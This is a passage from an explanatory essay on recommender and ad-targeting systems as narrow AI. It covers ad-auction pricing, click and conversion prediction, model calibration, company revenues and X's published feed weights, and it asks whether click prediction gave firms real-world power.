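# Recommender and Ad-Targeting Systems as Narrow AI That Gained Real-World Power

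## The question and the systems it concerns

Recommender and ad-targeting systems are computer programs that predict how a particular person will respond to an item, such as a video, post or advertisement, and use that prediction to choose what the person sees. They fill the feeds of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and pick the ads beside Google's search results. Both are narrow AI, meaning that they perform one kind of task and cannot do others. A program that ranks ads, for example, cannot write a letter or drive a car. These systems are nonetheless central to some of the largest businesses in the world.

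Other narrow systems are better known for their skill. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation. No human can now hope to win a match against the best programs at either game. Those victories changed how people study and play, and AlphaGo encouraged much research, but neither program gave its owner a market, an audience or a say in government. Google, meanwhile, was already earning most of its revenue from advertising, which depends on predicting which ads a person will click.

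The contrast bears on an argument about more capable machines. Some writers on AI risk take comfort from the game-playing programs, and their view, the optimistic reading, rests on three premises:

1. Some narrow systems are far better than people at what they do.
2. That superiority has seldom brought real-world power.
3. So superior intelligence need not bring decisive power, meaning enough power to prevail over everyone who resists.

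The third premise generalises from the first two, so it depends on which cases are counted. Chess and Go support it. Click prediction looks like a large exception to the second premise, but it is one only if the systems are better than people at their task and their predictions produced the power instead of merely accompanying it. A company that owned the only bridge into a city and had the world's best toll-collecting software would still be rich mostly because of the bridge.

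### What the systems do

A recommender chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. When someone opens a video app, the system first picks a manageable set of candidates from an enormous catalog. For each candidate, it estimates how likely the person is to watch to the end, press "like" or share. It combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring videos at the top. The system then records what the person does, and these records become training examples for the next version of the model.

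The log records clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares, which are usually called engagement. This behaviour is only an indirect guide to what people value, because someone who watches a quarrel to the end out of irritation adds the same watch time as someone who enjoys it.

An ad-targeting system makes the same sort of prediction for advertisers. It often predicts the click-through rate (CTR), the share of an item's appearances that lead to a click. Advertisers usually care more about conversions, which are actions they want people to take after seeing an ad, such as buying something, signing up or installing an app. Conversions are harder to record and predict than clicks, which are plentiful and which the platform can record immediately, because conversions are rarer and often happen on another company's site. The prediction is then used in an ad auction, an automatic sale of each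 ad space that weights advertisers' bids by predicted response.

Alphabet, Google's parent, states in its quarterly filing that paid clicks "represent engagement by users", as Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Alphabet defines cost-per-click as click-driven revenue divided by the number of paid clicks. In the third quarter of 2026, clicks on Google's own properties rose 8 percent and cost-per-click rose 4 percent. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 12 percent, which matches the growth in revenue from search and related services reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

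In a feed, the recommender fills most of the places with posts or videos that keep the user there, and the ad system fills the rest and charges for them. The recommender earns no advertising money by itself, and the ad system needs the audience that the recommender keeps. They also compete, because each ad takes a place where another post might have held the user longer, so the firm has to decide how much attention to use for revenue today. *字节跳动2026上半年收入1200亿美元，增速30%，赶超腾讯阿里* (虎嗅网, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, in similar terms. According to the article, ByteDance's real business is turning users' time into money rather than short video, and it does this by using algorithms to understand users and allocate their attention.

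Search works a little differently. When a person types "plumber near me", the ad system can start from that query instead of inferring what the person wants from last week's viewing. Google does not have to hold that person's attention for an hour to sell the ad. The pairing of recommender and ad system therefore describes Meta, ByteDance and YouTube better than it describes Google's search business.

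Firms find out whether a change to either system works by running an A/B test. They randomly assign users to two groups, give one group the new version, keep the other on the old one, and compare the results. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, any difference in results too large for chance to explain must come from the change.

Without randomisation, it can be hard to tell what caused a difference between two groups. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said that advertisers who used its AI business assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions at the same cost per conversion than similar businesses that did not, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The recommendations may have caused the increase, but the firms that used them may already have been paying closer attention to their advertising. Comparing them with similar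 businesses only partly rules this out.

Even a perfect A/B test compares only two versions of a system inside one company, usually over days or weeks. It cannot measure how the company would have fared if it had never owned a good system, or if a rival had owned the same one.

### Three kinds of power

"Power" can mean several things in discussions of technology companies, and each needs separate evidence. Three matter here: income, a market position that rivals cannot erode, and influence over what people believe and what governments do.

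Income is the easiest to measure. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26 percent more than a year earlier. EconoTimes reported that advertising supplied $63.06 billion of that, or nearly 98 percent.

Alphabet is larger, and its business is more mixed. Its revenue for the same quarter was $127.58 billion, of which $82.01 billion came from Google's advertising, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the results. Advertising's share of revenue was 64 percent, down from 72 percent a year before. Advertising grew by 11 percent over that year, but revenue from cloud computing doubled. Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion, over three quarters of the advertising total, according to Xinhua. PPC Land (2026) put ad revenue for the previous quarter at $11.1 billion for YouTube and $7.3 billion for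 the Google Network, which places ads on other companies' sites and apps. So YouTube, the part of Google's advertising most like Meta's recommended feed with ads in it, is a fairly small part of the whole.

ByteDance is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts, so its figures are less certain. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* relies on three people with knowledge of the results. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), which summarises that report, gives revenue of $120 billion for the first half of 2026, up about 30 percent. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, a longer Chinese account of the same report, notes that Meta took in $117 billion over the same six months. 董 puts ByteDance's 2025 revenue at about $200 billion, while 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利*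 (2026) repeats a figure of $186 billion. The gap between these two figures gives a fair idea of how reliable the totals are. The totals also do not separate advertising from other revenue, and 虎嗅网 lists e-commerce and local services alongside advertising as the main supports of ByteDance's business in China.

Together, Meta and Alphabet took in about $145 billion from advertising in three months, or nearly $1.6 billion a day. This money lets them act outside advertising. Rijo reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, mostly on data centres, servers and chips for AI. That was more than the $39.2 billion in operating income from the segment that contains search, YouTube and the ad network, and Alphabet also borrowed money and sold new shares. Still, a firm without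 the advertising business could hardly have spent on that scale.

These sums are an upper limit on what prediction adds to each firm's income, but they give no lower limit, so they don't measure the value of an algorithm. Meta credited its AI-powered recommendations and ad systems with helping engagement and sales, but EconoTimes observed that the company did not specify how much of the increase in revenue came from AI.

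A market position that rivals cannot erode is harder to see in the accounts, because it depends on whether users and advertisers would stay if someone offered them something better. Size is weak evidence of this. ByteDance's apps hold 40 percent of the time that people in China spend in the country's fifty leading apps, against 29 percent for those of its rival Tencent, according to 虎嗅网. That share would be the same whether people stayed for the better ranking, for their favourite performers, or out of habit. Growth is also ambiguous, because a strong newcomer in a fast-growing market can expand without taking anything from the incumbent. ByteDance drew level with Meta in a half-year when Meta's revenue rose by 30 percent.

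Much besides ranking may be involved, judging by Alphabet's costs. In the third quarter it paid $16.37 billion in traffic acquisition costs, by 凤凰网's figures, or about a fifth of its advertising revenue. Some of that went to other sites for carrying Google's ads, and the rest went to browser makers, phone makers and others who send searches to Google. Even if the product is excellent, these payments make it difficult to credit the product alone.

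Influence over beliefs and governments is the most disputed kind of power, and platforms can gain it in two different ways. A platform's ranking and ads may change what users think, buy or vote for. Its owners may also influence officials through lobbying, donations or the company's importance to the economy, as large banks and oil companies did before recommenders existed. The second route needs money, which can come from click prediction or any other business.

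Governments can still penalize and restrict these firms despite their great income. In August 2026 Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories to pay up to about $18.59 billion over teenagers' mental health. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal, and Gerut reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) that the violations the jury found could have brought a penalty of nearly $220 billion. 董 recounts that ByteDance sold 80 percent of TikTok's US data-security business to an American-controlled joint venture in January 2026 but kept the entity that runs the app's revenue operations. These cases are evidence against inferring political influence from revenue, though they do not rule out such influence,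 since a weaker firm might have fared worse.

### From prediction to political influence

Four links would have to hold for a click predictor to account for all three kinds of power. At each link, the useful comparison is between the firm as it is and the same firm with a worse predictor. The result depends heavily on how much worse that predictor is. Almost any trained model would look indispensable compared with a feed in random order. Its advantage would be smaller over a feed that put the most popular items first, and might be slight over a competent rival's model. A large estimate and a small one can therefore both be correct if they use different baselines.

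The first link is from better prediction to higher revenue. Better predictions should put ads in front of people who are more likely to respond, and advertisers should pay more for those ads. The evidence for this link can be fairly direct, because firms run A/B tests on their ad systems. Researchers outside the firms can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor for some people or firms and researchers can estimate its effect.

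The second step is from prediction to attention. People spend a great deal of time in recommended feeds, but some of them would have spent it there anyway, to keep up with friends or because they had nothing better to do. The recommender's effect is the additional time people spend there and any change in what they watch.

Revenue and attention must then turn into dominance, and this third link has more rival explanations than the first two. A product may gain from a network effect, becoming more valuable to each user as more people use it. It may be the default, the option a user gets without choosing, such as the search engine preset in a browser. To profit from an algorithm, a firm also needs what economists call complementary assets, which here are users, data, distribution, advertisers and capital. Earlier good predictions may have produced some of these assets. A better ranking attracts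 users, their behaviour supplies data, and the data improves the ranking. Where such a loop exists, the division of credit between the algorithm and the assets depends partly on the starting date one chooses.

The last step, from dominance to political influence, is the largest. A billion people can see a feed without it changing their minds, and a targeted ad that sells shoes may do little to change a settled political opinion. But a small effect on a very large electorate could decide a close election, and an effect that small is hard to detect even in a large experiment.

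## How click prediction becomes advertising revenue

When someone opens a feed or submits a search, the platform has a fraction of a second to fill a few ad spaces. The auction for each space multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click, so much of the link between prediction and revenue is arithmetic.

### From page load to payment

Suppose a man opens Instagram while waiting for a bus. To show him an ad, Meta's systems go through four steps:

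1. They retrieve candidates. Advertisers have set limits such as country, age and budget, and a fast model cuts the eligible ads to a number that a slower, more accurate model can handle.
2. The slower model estimates, for each remaining ad, the chance that he will click on it or go on to buy something.
3. The auction multiplies each bid by that estimate, gives the space to the ad with the highest result and works out a price.
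4. The app shows the ad, and Meta's servers log what he does as training data.

Search ads go through the same steps, except that retrieval starts from the query. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google's system matched the query to keywords that advertisers had chosen, then gave the auction an estimated click probability for each ad.

The multiplication in step 3 tells the platform what each ad is likely to earn. For an advertiser who pays by the click, the formula is:

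expected revenue per thousand showings = 1000 × bid × predicted CTR

The thousand is only a convention that keeps the numbers readable. The bid is the most the advertiser will pay, so the formula gives a ceiling, and the auction usually charges less. For an advertiser who pays only for conversions, the formula needs a second prediction:

expected revenue per thousand showings = 1000 × bid per conversion × predicted CTR × predicted chance that a click leads to a conversion

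An advertiser might offer $40 for each purchase. If the system predicts that 1 percent of viewers will click and 5 percent of those will buy, the ad is worth up to $20 per thousand showings, and the auction can compare it with an ad whose advertiser pays per click. Errors in the two predictions also multiply, so if both are 20 percent too high, the estimated value is 44 percent too high.

### How the auction came to depend on predictions

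Selling early online ads did not require predicting clicks. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) traces the market back to 1994, when websites charged a flat fee per thousand showings and a minimum contract typically cost a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, which later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, began selling ads by the click. Advertisers bid on a keyword, the highest bidder got the top place, and each advertiser paid its own bid for every click.

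Under that rule, advertisers kept changing their bids. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, two ad positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. The $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 to take the top one, the $4 advertiser responds with $2.03, and so on. Advertisers had good reason to pay for software that rebid for them, and whoever had the fastest software had an advantage.

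Google's AdWords Select, launched in February 2002, used a generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays per click only what it needs to keep its position. In the simplest version, that is the next bid down, so with bids of $10, $4 and $2, the top advertiser pays $4 and the second pays $2. Lowering one's own bid by a cent no longer saves anything. Overture adopted the same principle. By 2005, Google's auctions supplied over 98 percent of its $6.14 billion in revenue.

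Under this rule, an advertiser can sometimes earn more by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose the two places bring 200 and 199 clicks, and a click is worth $10 to the top advertiser. If it bids $10, it earns a surplus of $1,200. If it bids $3, it drops to second place and loses one click, but its surplus rises to $1,592 because each click costs $2 instead of $4. Bids are therefore an imperfect guide to what advertisers think a click is worth.

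In 2006, Yahoo still ranked ads by bid alone, while Google multiplied each bid by a quality score, which was originally the ad's estimated click-through rate (CTR). By 2009, the major search engines generally ranked ads by bid times predicted CTR (Varian, *Online Ad Auctions*, 2009). An ad that nobody clicks earns the platform nothing, however high the bid, so bid times predicted CTR is a better guide to revenue than the bid alone.

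To keep its place, the winner's price times its own CTR must match the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's CTR. Rearranging gives the price:

price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted CTR ÷ winner's predicted CTR

An advertiser therefore pays less per click for an ad that people are more likely to click. Google's score later included other factors, such as the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's page. One reason to look beyond the current click, according to Varian, is that people who have a bad experience after clicking on an ad tend to click less in future.

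### Two ads competing for one space

Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 a click for an ad with a true CTR of 1 percent, and advertiser B bids $1.00 for an ad with a true CTR of 3 percent. With correct predictions, the expected revenue per thousand showings is $20 for A's ad and $30 for B's, so B wins. B pays $2.00 × 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or about $0.67 a click. A thousand showings of B's ad bring 30 clicks and $20 in revenue.

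If the model instead predicts 1.5 percent for B, B's expected revenue falls to $15, so A wins and pays $1.00 × 0.015 ÷ 0.01, or $1.50 a click. A thousand showings then bring 10 clicks and $15. The table also shows the result under the older rule of ranking by bid alone, where A wins and pays B's bid.

| How the auction ranks the ads | Winner | Price per click | Clicks per thousand showings | Revenue per thousand showings |
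|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bid alone | A | $1.00 | 10 | $10 |
| By bid × predicted CTR, with B's CTR predicted as 1.5% | A | $1.50 | 10 | $15 |
| By bid × predicted CTR, with both predictions correct | B | $0.67 | 30 | $20 |

With these two ads, good prediction earns the platform $10 more per thousand showings than no prediction, and $5 more than a poor model. The poor model's error also hurts advertisers. If the bids reflect what a click is worth, B would have got $30 worth of clicks for $20, whereas A gets $20 worth for $15. The error therefore loses $10 of value, half of it the platform's and half the advertisers'.

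However, greater accuracy does not raise revenue in every auction. If the model predicted B's CTR correctly but overestimated A's at 1.4 percent, B would still win, but its price would rise to $0.93 and the platform would collect $28. The platform would profit at B's expense, at least until B noticed that it was paying too much per click and lowered its bid. This is one reason firms test a new model on live traffic instead of relying on accuracy alone.

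The example also shows that revenue depends on competition among advertisers. When the predictions are correct, the winner pays what the runner-up was expected to bring in. Without A, B would pay only the platform's minimum price, however good the model. In a proprietary sample of ad auctions, Varian, who worked at Google, found that advertisers got value worth between 2 and 2.3 times what they paid, but that their surplus tended to be smaller on pages where every ad space was taken. A platform with an excellent predictor but few advertisers would leave most of the value with the advertisers.

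### Why the order is not enough

In the case where A wrongly wins, the model still correctly ranks B as more likely to get a click. The auction goes wrong because it multiplies the predictions by the bids, which makes the size of the gap between the predictions matter as well as their order. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) draws the same distinction between sorting ads by their chance of a click, which needs only the right order, and calculating an expected number of clicks, which needs correct probabilities.

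A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people click. For example, about 3 percent of the showings for which it predicts 3 percent should lead to a click. In a simple auction, doubling every predicted CTR would not change the winner or the price, because the price depends on the ratio of two predictions. But such errors can change the winner if a third advertiser offers $25 per thousand showings whether or not anyone clicks. B's ad is worth $30 per thousand showings and should win, but if the model halves every CTR, the ad appears to be worth $15 and loses.

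Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model that predicted the average CTR for every ad would be calibrated overall but useless for choosing between ads. Google's engineers therefore looked for good calibration across many slices of the data. When predictions for a slice were off, they could add a correction that maps predicted rates to observed ones without changing their order. McMahan and colleagues also report that, because clicks are rare, Google saved computing time by training on only a fraction of the searches in which nobody clicked on an ad. This would have made the predicted click rates too high, so the engineers gave extra weight to each of the no-click searches they kept.

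The training itself pushes predictions towards correct probabilities by means of a penalty called log loss. If p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, the penalty for one showing is:

log loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Under log loss, a prediction of 3 percent receives a penalty of about 3.5 if the person clicks and about 0.03 if the person does not. Confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. For an ad whose true CTR is 3 percent, predicting 3 percent gives the lowest average penalty, about 0.135. Predicting 1.5 percent raises the average to about 0.141. So the error that cost the platform a quarter of its revenue in the example raised B's log loss by only 4 percent. A given increase in log loss does not correspond to a fixed loss of revenue, since the same error might not change the winner if the bids were further apart.

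Log loss also depends on how common clicks are, which makes raw values hard to compare. Meta's engineers divide it by the loss they would get from always predicting the average click rate, and call the result normalized entropy. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's ad models, reports that a fall of 0.02 percent in this measure is enough to affect revenue measurably.

### From logistic regression to transformers

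Google's 2013 model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The system turned each showing of an ad into a list of features, such as the words in the query and in the ad. The model added up the weights assigned to the features present and used a fixed curve to turn the total into the probability of a click. It then adjusted those weights in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the outcome.

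Scale made click prediction difficult. The model had billions of weights, though it typically used only hundreds of them for each ad shown, and it made many billions of predictions a day. In some of Google's models, half the features appeared only once in billions of training examples. The training method saved memory by setting most weights to exactly zero. It also gave each feature its own learning rate, so that weights with little data could still change quickly while well-established ones changed little. Separate learning rates cut the error by 11.2 percent on one measure of how well the model separated clicks from non-clicks. McMahan and colleagues considered a 1 percent reduction large in this setting.

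A weighted sum can learn that an ad does well in the evening and that it does well with students, but it cannot learn that the ad does well with students in the evening unless an engineer adds that combination as a feature. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes how Facebook addressed this by putting decision trees in front of the regression. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the showing, and the branch the showing reaches becomes a combined feature for the regression. The two methods together beat either one alone by over 3 percent. Facebook then had over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers.

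Neural networks took over much of the work of finding such combinations. They represent each user, ad or advertiser as an embedding, a learned list of numbers, with similar items having similar numbers. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes the company's move from embedding-based models to models that process a person's past behaviour as a sequence, and then to much larger ones. The sequence models use ideas from the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which learns how much weight to give each item in a sequence when interpreting the others. Transformer-based designs now dominate industrial recommenders, according to *RankUp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent.

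In Meta's current system, a retrieval system called Andromeda cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, as MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval* reported. According to Meta (2024), the stage it replaced relied on many hand-written rules and offered only limited personalisation. An ad that retrieval drops cannot win, whatever its bid, so a mistake here does as much harm as a mistake in ranking and is harder to notice.

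The ranking stage has to score the remaining ads almost instantly. Meta (2026) describes a ranking model, launched on Instagram at the end of 2025, that has about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Older versions reprocessed the person's history for every ad, while the new one processes it once per request and reuses the result for all the candidates. In recommenders, most parameters usually sit in embedding tables, which work like a vast card index, so the parameter count alone does not imply the reasoning ability of a large language model of similar size.

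A tenth of a second is too short to process years of behaviour, so Meta also runs a separate, larger model of the user on Facebook in advance. Xiong and colleagues explain that this model runs mainly when a person buys something or takes some other valuable action. It compresses a long history of the person's behaviour into 2,048 numbers and stores them. When an ad space comes up, the ranking model fetches those numbers and combines them with more recent behaviour.

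This arrangement loses information because the larger model has to summarise the person before it considers any particular ad. Only about half of an improvement in the user model reached the final ranking. When the person's history was limited to 1,000 events, an even mix of ads seen and conversions gave the best predictions. Ad views alone gave the worst. Conversions alone were nearly as bad, because they are so rare that filling the list required old purchases that no longer reflected the person's interests.

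According to Meta (2025), another large model, GEM, improves the company's other ad models. Language models also help by turning the text and images of ads into numbers that the ranking model can use. The ranking model has a design taken from chatbots and uses some inputs from language models, but it is still not general, because its output is a set of probabilities that someone will click or buy.

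A few companies have begun to merge the stages. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that generates a suitable ad's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. The last piece is an estimate of the ad's expected revenue per thousand showings. Training gives purchases more weight than clicks, and gives more weight to users who are worth more to advertisers. In effect, the model also learns the auction formula.

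### Automated bidding

In Varian's account, an advertiser chose one bid for a keyword, and that bid applied to many auctions. In principle, the advertiser should have bought clicks until one more click cost as much as it was worth, but it could learn how cost varied with the bid only by experimenting.

Platforms now offer to do this themselves. Under automated bidding the advertiser states a goal and a budget, for example as many purchases as possible at about $40 each for $1,000 a day. The platform decides who should see the ad and what to bid each time. The basic calculation is:

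bid per click = value of a conversion × predicted chance that a click leads to one

The system bids $2.00 for a person with a 5 percent chance of buying after a click and $0.40 for someone with a 1 percent chance. It then multiplies all the bids by a common factor to keep spending on schedule. If the money is running out too early in the day, the system lowers the factor, and the campaign loses auctions it was only just winning.

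An ad's goal can be something other than a purchase. Chen and colleagues describe a single conversion model that serves 32 objectives for ads on Tencent's WeChat.

Automated bidding makes prediction more important, because the platform now uses its conversion estimate to set the bid as well as the ranking. A shop that once chose its own keywords and prices now supplies an ad, a budget and a report of each sale, and the platform combines that report with the results of everyone else's campaigns. This depends on sales data from other companies' sites and apps, as became clear in 2021 when Apple restricted tracking on iPhones. The platform now sells the space, bids on the buyer's behalf and counts the results. An advertiser can check whether it spent $40 on ads per purchase, but it can't tell from that figure alone whether the ads caused the purchases.

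### Where the process breaks down

Clicks arrive within seconds, but purchases may take days. If someone puts a coat in a basket on Monday and pays for it on Tuesday, Monday's showing will be recorded as a failure until then. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (Pak, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online retailer Coupang that waits for a set period before labelling a showing. If half of all purchases came after the first day, a model trained on one-day-old records would predict about half the true rate. Waiting longer gives better labels but leaves the model out of date. Coupang's system ranks products in a shop's search results, but ad platforms face the same trade-off. Because purchases are rare, Coupang's model also learns to predict clicks and additions to the basket.

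New ads have no record, and their first hundred showings reveal very little. An ad with a true CTR of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of getting no clicks in that time. One remedy is to judge a new ad by its content. Xue and colleagues replace arbitrary ID numbers with codes derived from the video, the product and the advertiser, so that the model can apply what it has learned from similar ads. Meta also says that its GenRecs system can make good predictions for new ads with little history (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). But content doesn't fully predict performance, because two ads with the same video can perform very differently at Kuaishou if one advertiser wants installs and the other wants sales.

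The other remedy is to show the ad and see whether people click on it, at the risk of giving space to a poor one. Google's engineers tracked how much data supported each prediction, partly to balance trying uncertain ads against using proven ones.

The hardest problem is that the system learns about clicks only from the ads it chooses to show. In the example above, the model underestimated B, so A won. B was then not shown, and the model got no evidence that B was better than predicted. If the model had overestimated B, B would have won, people would have clicked less than expected, and the next round of training would have corrected the error. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates. Position also distorts the click data, because an ad gets more clicks at the top of the page than lower down. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) handles this by treating the observed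 CTR as one number for the ad multiplied by another for its position.

Such corrections help only with ads that have appeared somewhere. McMahan and colleagues concluded that, because of this feedback, nobody could guarantee the effect of a calibration correction in theory without strong additional assumptions.

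## How recommenders capture attention and steer behaviour

In an ad auction, advertisers tell the platform what a click or a sale is worth to them. Nobody bids on the ordinary posts in a feed, so the platform decides how much a like, a comment or a minute of viewing is worth, and the recommender uses those values in place of bids.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which few other platforms have done. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that a version released earlier in 2026 showed the algorithm's structure but not exactly how it evaluated posts. The company published the working weights on 13 August, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

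When someone opens the feed, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. To find the rest, one neural network makes an embedding of the person's history, another makes one for each post, and the system retrieves the closest matches. This method is related to matrix factorisation, the technique associated with the Netflix Prize. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

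A transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1 next estimates how the person would respond to each remaining post. The responses X (2026) lists include likes, replies, reposts, shares and time spent looking at the post, as well as negative ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's account of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions in it. The model compares each post only with the person's history, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch.

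The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

The recommender applies further rules, selects the top 50 posts, drops any that fail a visibility check and shows 35. It then adds whatever the person does next to the history that the model will use for later requests.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose the system is comparing a holiday photo with a question about a local school. The model gives the photo a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment. It gives the question a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a comment. The table shows the scores under three sets of weights. The third set is what X uses for likes and replies.

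| Weight of a like | Weight of a comment | Photo's score | Question's score | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | Photo |
| 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | Question |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | Question |

The question ranks above the photo once a comment counts more than three times as much as a like. The predictions are the same in every row, so a more accurate model would not show which order is right. Somebody at the firm has to choose the weights, and an A/B test can help only after somebody has decided which result counts as success.

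X gives a weight of 20 to copying a post's link and −234 to reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count what other people have done. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score. If the model gave the viewer a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the question, the question's score in the last row would fall by 0.234, from 0.17 to about −0.06.

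Firms often change the weights their recommenders give to likes, replies and other engagement. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes how the weights Twitter first published in 2023 put replies far above likes. By the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* appeared, the company had updated them. Facebook made a much-discussed change to its weights in 2018.

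Several hand-written rules still adjust the score after X's model makes its predictions. X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, which may be a fair description of the prediction step alone. An author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third 43.75 percent, so that one busy account does not fill the feed. Posts from strangers keep 75 percent. For original posts between people who follow each other, the weight of a reply can rise from 5 to 20. If the photo came from a mutual follower and the question from a stranger, the photo would score 0.25 and the question about 0.13, reversing their order in the last row.

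Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, much as ad systems test new ads to learn how they perform. Finally, the software that inserts ads may reorder the ranked posts so each ad appears beside suitable material.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a viewer who left after ten seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. In 2012 YouTube changed its system to favour watch time. The new target amounts to a second prediction multiplied by the first:

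expected watch time per showing = predicted CTR × expected watch time after a click

A video with a misleading title might have a click-through rate of 10 percent and hold viewers for an average of 30 seconds, which gives 3 seconds of watch time per showing. Another might have a click-through rate of 4 percent and hold them for five minutes, which gives 12 seconds. A recommender that ranks by watch time instead of clicks would therefore place the second video above the first.

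YouTube's recommender, as Covington, Adams and Sargin described it in 2016, used deep neural networks both to find candidate videos and to rank them. *Telepath* (2017) cites it as one of the best-known early uses of deep learning in large recommenders. To train the ranking model, Google's engineers weighted each clicked video by how long people had watched it, so the model's output approximated expected watch time instead of the chance of a click.

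Ranking videos by watch time has its own bias, because people may spend less time on a two-minute video that answers their question than on a ten-minute video that gets to the answer slowly. Most large feeds now combine several targets. X, for example, adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second a person is predicted to spend on it, so 25 predicted seconds count as much as a 20 percent chance of a like.

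### Faster and generative recommenders

A recommender can respond to new behaviour either by feeding the person's latest actions into an unchanged model or by retraining the model. X's feed does the first, although someone who refreshes within three minutes may get posts the system has already scored. Monolith, a system ByteDance's engineers described in 2022, does the second. It trains continuously on incoming user actions and sends updates to the live model within minutes, so a video that becomes popular at noon can affect predictions soon afterwards.

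The larger recent change is the generative recommender. Like Kuaishou's ad model, it generates suitable items instead of scoring items from a list. In 2024, Meta's researchers published one that treats a person's actions as a sequence to continue. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) applies the approach to finding ads on ByteDance's Chinese video app. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for shopping on Kuaishou, one of Douyin's rivals. It recommends products, short videos and live streams, and serves over 400 million people a day.

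Most generative recommenders still only retrieve candidates for another model to rank, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Kuaishou's OneRec was the first to replace the whole sequence of stages. OneRec first learned to predict what people watched, then was trained by reinforcement learning to favour suggestions that a separate reward model scored highly. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) notes that OneRec's successor takes its rewards directly from users' reactions. Reinforcement learning can improve the first few suggestions while pushing other good items further down the list. That does little harm if users see only the first few, but it matters if another model needs a long list to choose from.

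The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes an A/B test of OneRec against Kuaishou's existing system on the company's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. Used alone, the generative model raised time spent in the app by 0.01 percent on one feed and 0.06 percent on the other, roughly matching the old system. When a reward model chose among its suggestions, the gains were 0.54 and 1.24 percent, or about 19 and 45 seconds a day for a person who spends an hour a day in the app. Kuaishou treats even a 0.1 percent change as statistically significant. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* observes that the better version uses the generative model as a retrieval stage again.

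OneRec made recommendation much cheaper for Kuaishou, with computing costs that *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts at 10.6 percent of the old system's. But it increased attention only slightly, at least compared with a system that engineers had already spent years improving.

### Personalised podcasts at Spotify

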